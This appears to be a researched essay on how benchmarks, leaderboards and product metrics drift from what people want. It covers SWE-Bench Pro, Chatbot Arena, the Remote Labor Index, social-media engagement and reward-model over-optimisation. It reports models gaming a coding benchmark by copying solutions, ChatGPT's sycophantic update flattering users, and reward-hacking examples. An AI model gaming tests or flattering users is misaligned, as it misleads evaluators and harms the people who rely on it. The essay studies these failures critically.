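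A score of 80.3 per cent is suspiciously high when so many tasks are broken. The best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, but OpenAI, which found fewer faults than the engineers, considered only 531 sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that OpenAI considered broken, or at least 105 broken tasks if the engineers were right. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses about hidden requirements could explain others.

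According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models cheated by copying the correct solution from a project's history of changes. This resembles contamination, except that the model finds the answer during the test. The firm switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, which changed the ranking. OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's index and overtook Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. A team choosing between the two could have picked a different product because of one faulty benchmark.

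Models almost certainly became much better at programming in those eight months, but we can't tell from the benchmark exactly how much better. The tasks were presumably just as broken when the best model scored 23.3 per cent, so their faults alone can't explain a rise of 57 points. Copying and contamination could explain part of it, although in its February tests OpenAI found contamination to be much rarer in SWE-Bench Pro than in its predecessor.

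### Chatbot Arena

One response to these problems is to let people judge the answers. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, is a website where anyone can enter a request, get answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. It has no fixed list of questions that could leak, and no hidden test that could reject a good answer because of a function's name.

The organisers can't simply rank models by how often they win, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents would look too good. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. It gives each chatbot i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

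probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If model A has strength 3 and model B has strength 1, A should win 75 per cent of their contests. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If B and a third model, C, beat each other equally often, the fitted strengths imply that A would also beat C 75 per cent of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. The Arena reports these strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of contests, leaving ties aside.

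This works only if each rating comes from a fair sample of contests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the Arena did not meet this condition. They analysed data on 2 million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they say this experience prompted the study.

Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that companies could privately test unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

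Reporting only the best of several scores raises a rating even if all the variants are identical. Suppose each measured rating has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten ratings will then be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high.

The size of this effect on the real Arena is disputed. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which it says shrinks towards zero as new votes come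 in after release.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly points out that the error margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company exploits that noise when it keeps the higher of two scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

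The organisers have a better argument about variants that really differ. They say that if voters prefer one of them, the Arena has helped the company find its best model, as a good benchmark should. This is reasonable as long as "best" means what the Arena's voters like. A company that tries 27 variants is choosing the one that suits those voters and their questions, and other users may want something else. The Arena's visitors include many software developers, and a released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

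Companies could also learn from the contests, since a company that runs its own model receives every question visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. LMArena objected that the study put the share of open models at 8.8 per cent when the true figure was 40.9. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the study's figure of about 9 per cent covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights brings it to 38.6 per cent. LMArena also confirms that it shows the best models more often, to make the site more pleasant to use.

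Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training three versions of a small model for the same number of steps with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested all three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
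|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score stayed roughly flat, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the gains are specific to the Arena. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the real site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its scores have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena rankings. But that correlation was measured on models companies had already built, and it might not hold for a model trained on this kind of question.

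The flat exam scores are also weaker evidence than they look. MMLU measures knowledge, and training on real conversations might well make a model more pleasant or useful to talk to without improving its knowledge of law or chemistry. Singh and colleagues themselves say that multiple-choice exams fail to reflect how people now use chatbots. Settling the question would require testing the three versions with people who don't use the Arena.

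Ratings can also become outdated. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025, but a retired model keeps the rating it earned on the older mix of questions. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through produced a completely different ranking.

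Selective reporting is the clearest cause in this case, and the organisers plan to address it. If a company has tested more than ten variants at once, the organisers will mark its score as "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. They also promised to label retired models. The new votes will remove the part of a rating that came from luck, but they won't show whether a company has tuned its model to the tastes of the Arena's visitors, because the same visitors cast the new votes.

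### The Remote Labor Index

Another approach is to give agents real paid work and check whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to do this. The index contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on these projects, which were worth over $140,000 in total. Scale AI reports a median of about 11.5 hours of work and $200 per project.

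The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. An agent that produces most of a good animation gets no credit if the evaluators prefer the professional's version.

Scoring agents this way is expensive. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving each agent up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. A full run could cost up to $12,000, or $36,000 for Fable 5, not including the evaluators' pay.

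The Center tried to save money by building an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center tuned it on four older models until its overall pass rate matched the human one, at about 3 per cent. It then judged two newer models much too generously:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
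| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer check whether a new version is better than the last. But it would have greatly overstated how much work AI could do. According to the Center, this is because judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude and malformed 3D model. To notice the 3D model's flaws, a judge has to open the file in the right program and inspect it.

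Scores have risen quickly. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent by the summer of 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise up to the summer came from the Center giving agents better tools and larger budgets, and adding a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. These changes are a fair way to find out what AI can do at a given time, but they make the scores a poor measure of how much the models alone have improved.

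Even this metric is a proxy. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they point out that its tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Some direct evidence for this caution comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Hong (2026) tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that the group expects of an employee. Epoch AI is only one employer, but Fable 5.2's results show that a model can match paid freelancers on two projects in five and still fall short of what a particular workplace needs.

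## When do product metrics miss what users want?

Once a product is on the market, its developer can record what people do with it. Companies use these records, called telemetry, to calculate product metrics such as clicks, viewing time and retention (the share of users who come back).

Companies usually choose between two versions of a product by running a randomised comparison, or A/B test. They give the new version to a small, random group of users, keep a similar group on the old version, and compare the groups on some metric. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. If the metric rises, the company usually releases the new version. The test shows whether the change moved the metric, but not whether the metric was the right one to use.

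Suppose a social network tests two posts on 100 people each, and asks everyone who opens a post whether it was worth their time.

| | Post X | Post Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the post in their feed | 100 | 100 |
| People who opened it | 30 | 12 |
| People who called it worthwhile | 6 | 10 |
| Worthwhile, as a share of those who opened it | 20% | 83% |

X ranks higher by clicks, but Y ranks higher in the survey. A misleading headline on X could explain the difference, since 24 people regretted opening X, compared with two for Y.

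The example also suggests why a company might prefer clicks. With 100 people per post, a gap of 18 clicks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of four in the survey easily could be. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the survey difference at the usual significance level, the network would need about 720 people per post, compared with fewer than 80 for the clicks. If only one person in twenty answered the survey, the network would have to show each post to more than 14,000 people.

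### Impulses and considered preferences

Judging what users want by their behaviour makes sense if people do what they want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question that assumption with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. In their model, a platform is in the host's position. It wants to make its users happy but can only see how long they stay.

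In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The user looks at one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking about leaving.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered self is still interested.
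- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead.

On average the considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no value but still cost W each. This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

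expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self can also look ahead, and it won't open the app at all if the expected net value is negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.947 | 19 | 19 |
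| Harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The platform observes only the number of items, so it cannot tell the second and third rows apart, although the user gains almost nothing in the third. If the platform kept making its content harder to stop consuming, sessions would lengthen until p reached about 0.91, where they would average 20 items and the net value would be zero. Beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when only p changes, the setting that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

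They don't conclude that tempting content is always bad. If more tempting items are also more valuable, session length and user happiness can rise together up to a point, then diverge. But a platform can't tell from behaviour within a session whether it has passed that point.

This model is theoretical, and it assumes that users can predict how much they will get from a visit. It also puts what people want on reflection ahead of what they want in the moment, but a person who laughs at silly videos hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But the ones based on their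 ideal preferences left them feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that optimised for clicks might therefore lose money in the end, though people who are willing to pay don't always do so.

A related argument has reached the courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they said could lead to longer and less intentional use. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, and both companies have appealed. The verdict means that a company may have to defend in court a feature that raises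 viewing time, but one person's case can't show how often long sessions are unwanted.

### Twitter's two timelines

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of conflict on Twitter, now called X. Twitter offered its users two timelines. One showed the latest tweets from the accounts they followed, and the other ranked tweets by predicted engagement. In April 2023, engagement meant ten kinds of behaviour, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

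In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, hiding them from view as it did. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

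The researchers report differences between the timelines in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological timeline.

| What participants reported | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
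| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, so engagement gave some information about what they wanted. For political tweets, the preference was reversed. This effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Participants could answer yes, indifferent or no, and 0.18 standard deviations is at most 9 per cent of the distance from no to yes.

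Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about 20. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked one. But hostility fell mainly because the timeline had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform that gave people exactly what they asked for might therefore show them fewer opposing views, which matters to people other than the user.

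The study has several limits. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they may have tired of answering questions about so many tweets. The third timeline could draw on only 20 tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. The study also captured a single moment, so it doesn't show whether people would have been happier after a month with a different timeline.

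### ChatGPT's flattering update

A company could respond by asking users directly whether they liked what they got, as ChatGPT already does with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

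OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and an algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, and it has not shown how much each contributed.

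Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI says its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some of its expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, and a month earlier had published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) with the MIT Media Lab, but this work was not yet part of its release process. It released the model despite the testers' concerns because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

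Unlike a click, a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, so the Kleinberg model doesn't fully explain this failure. Part of the problem was that a rating records only the user's first reaction. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blames too much weight on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may be pleased with an encouraging answer that evening and regret acting on it a month later. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same ratings as the training. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will score well in both training and testing.

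OpenAI promised to test specifically for sycophancy and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Feedback did eventually help OpenAI recognise the problem. It monitored early use, including what users told it, for two days after the release, and by the Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving.

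### YouTube and Facebook change their metrics

Some companies have changed a metric before a public failure forced them to. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) pieces together two cases from public posts, published interviews, technical papers and a call with investors. Stray worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. His blog version of the paper, published by the Partnership as *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, discloses that Facebook and Google help to fund the organisation.

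In 2011 Cristos Goodrow, an engineer at YouTube, urged the company to maximise the time people spent watching videos instead of the number they watched. He argued that someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than someone who watches all of a one-minute video. YouTube set a target of a billion hours a day, and its engineers looked for changes that would raise watch time by as little as 0.2 per cent. In 2016 they found about 150. Even at 0.2 per cent each, these changes would together have raised watch time by about 35 per cent.

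YouTube did sometimes accept lower watch time. When it stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, watch time in the affected group was down half a per cent after three weeks. After three months it had risen above its earlier level, which Goodrow attributed to people finding more satisfying videos. A company that judged the change on a three-week test would have reversed it. However, this account comes from YouTube's own management, and other things may have changed over those three months.

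From 2015 YouTube also asked viewers whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations and used the answers to adjust its system, because it had learned that people could watch for longer without having a good experience. By 2019 its engineers were describing separate groups of objectives for engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. A like resembles a thumbs-up, so the satisfaction objectives could share some of the weaknesses that OpenAI later found.

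Facebook's change began with studies, cited by its researchers, suggesting that people feel worse after passively scrolling and better after interacting with friends. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that he was changing the product teams' goal from "relevant content" to "meaningful social interactions". Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content had been most meaningful to them. It then trained a model to predict which posts would lead to meaningful interactions and moved those posts up the feed. Related changes to video recommendations reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day.

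That loss is the best public evidence that the new goal affected the product, since a company has little reason to invent a fall in use when it talks to investors. It doesn't show that anyone was better off. Facebook didn't publish how far its measure of meaningful interactions rose, or whether users' well-being improved, and YouTube didn't publish its satisfaction scores. Stray found no record that either company consulted users about the choice of metric, although both surveyed them afterwards. He adds that a company could compare users with non-users before and after a change, as an IEEE standard on well-being proposes, but he knew of no published example.

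*A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* notes that the Facebook Files, disclosures about the company three years later, showed that many aspects of social media still harmed users' well-being. The new metric therefore probably did not solve the problem. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it helped somewhat, did nothing or made things worse, because there is no public comparison with a Facebook that kept the old metric.

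### What usage data can show

Companies have good reasons to track retention and revenue. A service that can't pay its costs will close, and the people who value it will lose it. Retention is also some evidence of value to users, since a deaf person who opens a captioning app every working day for a year probably finds it useful. Stray treats effects on the business as legitimate concerns that any new metric has to accommodate. The recovery in YouTube's watch time suggests that the conflict between business and user interests may sometimes be temporary.

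Surveys have problems of their own. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms rarely learn users' stated preferences, so they still have to rank mainly by behaviour. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and some may describe the person they would like to be. If people say in a survey that they want long documentaries but almost nobody finishes one, the platform has reason to doubt their answers.

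Telemetry can also expose failures a company would rather not find. In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, a feature meant to help teenagers limit their time on the app. Four American states later sued Instagram's owner, Meta, accusing it of designing its apps to hook children, which Meta denied. Documents in the case showed that 1.8 per cent of teenagers used the feature (Stanciuc, 2026, *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less than hoped*). Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, told the court that uptake was lower than he had hoped and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner (NPR, 2026, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety trial*).

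The usage figure showed, without a survey, that the feature wasn't reaching most teenagers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that Mosseri objected to the emphasis on low usage. The figure does leave open whether the feature helped the few who used it, and whether the others didn't want it, didn't know about it or couldn't bring themselves to turn it on.

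In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that researchers don't need new tests of how AI systems behave in use, because companies already run A/B tests and track clicks, delays, retention and completed tasks. They accept that these measurements show whether a system achieves the goals of its deployer, the organisation that puts it into service. But they argue that the usual metrics don't cover users' need to be able to check an answer, or their need to avoid doing all the work of noticing and correcting the system's mistakes.

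Businesses that use chatbots to answer customers face this problem. *Meta adds new metrics to track business chatbot performance* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta gave these businesses new metrics on how well their chatbots were handling queries. Such metrics can help a shop find questions that its chatbot handles badly. But if the shop counts a query as resolved whenever the customer leaves without asking for a human, its successes would include customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer about the refund policy, as well as those who got the right answer.

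Vishwarupe and colleagues separate the deployer's interests from the user's too sharply in places. Both often want the task completed, and a wrong answer about refunds may eventually show up in the shop's data as a complaint. They also examined 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user to verify it, but they did not study what companies record internally. Some companies may already measure this, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree with the more constructive form of the objection, that the field should standardise what practitioners already do. For the shop, that might mean asking a random sample of customers a few days later whether the answer was right.

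## When does optimising a proxy fail, and when does it still help?

Optimising a proxy can improve the goal even while the gap between the two grows, so a growing gap is not always a reason to stop. It matters more whether the goal is still improving, has levelled off or has started to get worse. That depends on why the proxy and the goal differ, how far the optimisation goes, and whether anyone corrects the proxy during the process.

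### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional failure happens because choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. The student who comes top in an exam is probably able, but probably also had a good day and will tend to score lower next time.
- Extremal failure happens when optimisation reaches conditions in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it used to. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for, so its readings could predict damage well on ordinary days and badly in a hurricane.
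- Causal failure happens when acting on a measurement changes the thing measured. An energy company may pick a windy site, but windmills slow the wind, so once it has built enough of them the original readings no longer tell it how much power another would produce.
- Adversarial failure happens when people with other aims exploit the metric. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

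Campbell's police officers, who left unsolved crimes out of their records, are another adversarial case. The other three kinds of failure can occur even when nobody is trying to cheat. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable for any inexact metric, but it is often mild on its own.

### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of the captioning app and a test whose result is

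proxy = goal + error

The goal is how good a version really is. Goal and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The developer sees only the proxy and keeps the version with the highest score.

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the proxy has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, so the winning version scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of such a score is real. When both averages are zero, it becomes

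expected goal = proxy score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so about half of the winner's score is true quality, roughly 1.8, and the rest is error. A version picked at random would average 0, and one picked with a perfect test would average 2.5. The developer therefore gets about 70 per cent of the possible improvement, although the winner's score is about twice its true quality.

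With 10,000 versions instead of 100, the winner would score about 5.4 and its true quality would be about 2.7. Both the app's true quality and the amount by which the score overstates it would rise from about 1.8 to 2.7. Under these assumptions, choosing from more versions always helps, although the developer shouldn't believe the score. A company that publishes the best of 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena benefits from the same exaggeration.

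### Heavy-tailed errors

This result depends on extreme errors being very rare, as they are under the normal distribution. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, engineers might rank programs by speed using a timer that occasionally crashes and records almost no time. If they test enough programs, the "fastest" will be one whose timer crashed, and it will probably be no faster than average.

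The next table compares two kinds of error, both with variance 3, when the goal still follows a standard normal distribution. One kind of error is normal, and the other follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve.

| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
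| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

When a candidate's quality and the error in its score are both normally distributed, a huge value of either is so unlikely that a score of 10 nearly always comes from a good candidate with a large error. With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 10 most likely comes from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error. About one candidate in 7,000 would then score above 20, so a developer with enough candidates would do better to pick one that scored 3 than the one with the highest score.

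In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that if the goal and the error are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, then raising the required proxy score eventually returns the expected goal to its level before any selection. "Catastrophic" here means that the whole gain disappears, not that people end up worse off than when they started.

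In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separate cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it does harm. If the goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the proxy's error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises with the proxy score and then levels off. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the goal falls as scores rise among the top candidates. They suggest that in such cases a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal would not justify selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent, and that selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A metric can therefore agree very well with the goal across ordinary systems and still be a bad way to choose the best one.

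Most of these results assume that the size of the error is unrelated to how good the candidate is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, optimisation still raises the goal without limit. But they also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the worst candidates have the largest errors, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. In that example the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, so knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough to tell whether optimising the proxy will help.

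### Leaving out something people value

A proxy can also fail without any random error, because it omits part of the goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a content recommendation platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of all four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality.

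Suppose the platform starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality, which change together, and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, which also change together.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps people at first, but further optimisation cancels that benefit and finally leaves them worse off than at the start. The last step raises the proxy by 1 per cent but lowers the overall value by 12 per cent.

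The damage in this table stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases where the damage can go much further. They assume that people always want more of every attribute, that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and that limited resources force trade-offs. They also assume that, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. This condition tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns.

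Under these conditions, optimising any proxy that omits at least one attribute will eventually push the overall value below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers include and whichever algorithm they use.

The theorem describes what eventually happens when the optimiser pushes the proxy to its limit and nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a proxy can be safe if one of these conditions changes. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that would currently add the most value per unit of resources. Small steps then improve matters, provided the system doesn't waste resources. In the table, revenue and engagement quality are the right proxy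 at the start, because the platform has little of either, but the wrong one from the second row onwards.

Someone has to notice when the platform reaches the second row, though. The model assumes people can see the state of every attribute, but the designers left out diversity and well-being because they were hard to measure. So the remedy requires someone to check, at least occasionally, what the metric ignores, as YouTube did when it added satisfaction surveys to its viewing figures.

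A proxy can also mislead by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a reward function that adds a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state. Suppose reaching the real goal is worth 100 points, but the system then needs hundreds of steps to get back to where it can try again. If waiting in the intermediate state earns 5 points per step, the system will collect more points by staying there forever than by reaching the goal.

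### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues ran an experiment with GPT-3-generation language models and measured how success at a goal rose and then fell as its proxy was optimised. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. The chatbot learns to raise the reward model's score, which is a proxy for human preference.

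Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold standard" in place of people, because asking people to judge thousands of answers at every stage would have been too expensive. The model produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy model and checked how the gold-standard model's scores changed.

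They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To describe how far either method had moved the answers from the original chatbot's, they used d, the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, d is about 1.9 when n is 100 and 3.2 when n is 60,000. The gold scores fitted these curves:

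best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation counteracts this. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone by twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000.

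Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also gave better gold scores. As a safeguard, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. This penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier, though that may depend on the training settings.

Independent normal errors can't explain these results, because with such errors, optimising the proxy never makes the goal fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the results mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a proxy model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any the model learned from.

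Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of this add βd log k to the final gold score. As on the recommendation platform, correcting the proxy lets people optimise for longer.

The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment can't show what happens when people's ratings differ from what is good for them. That difference was part of the problem with the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, since the thumbs-up ratings came from real users.

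*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

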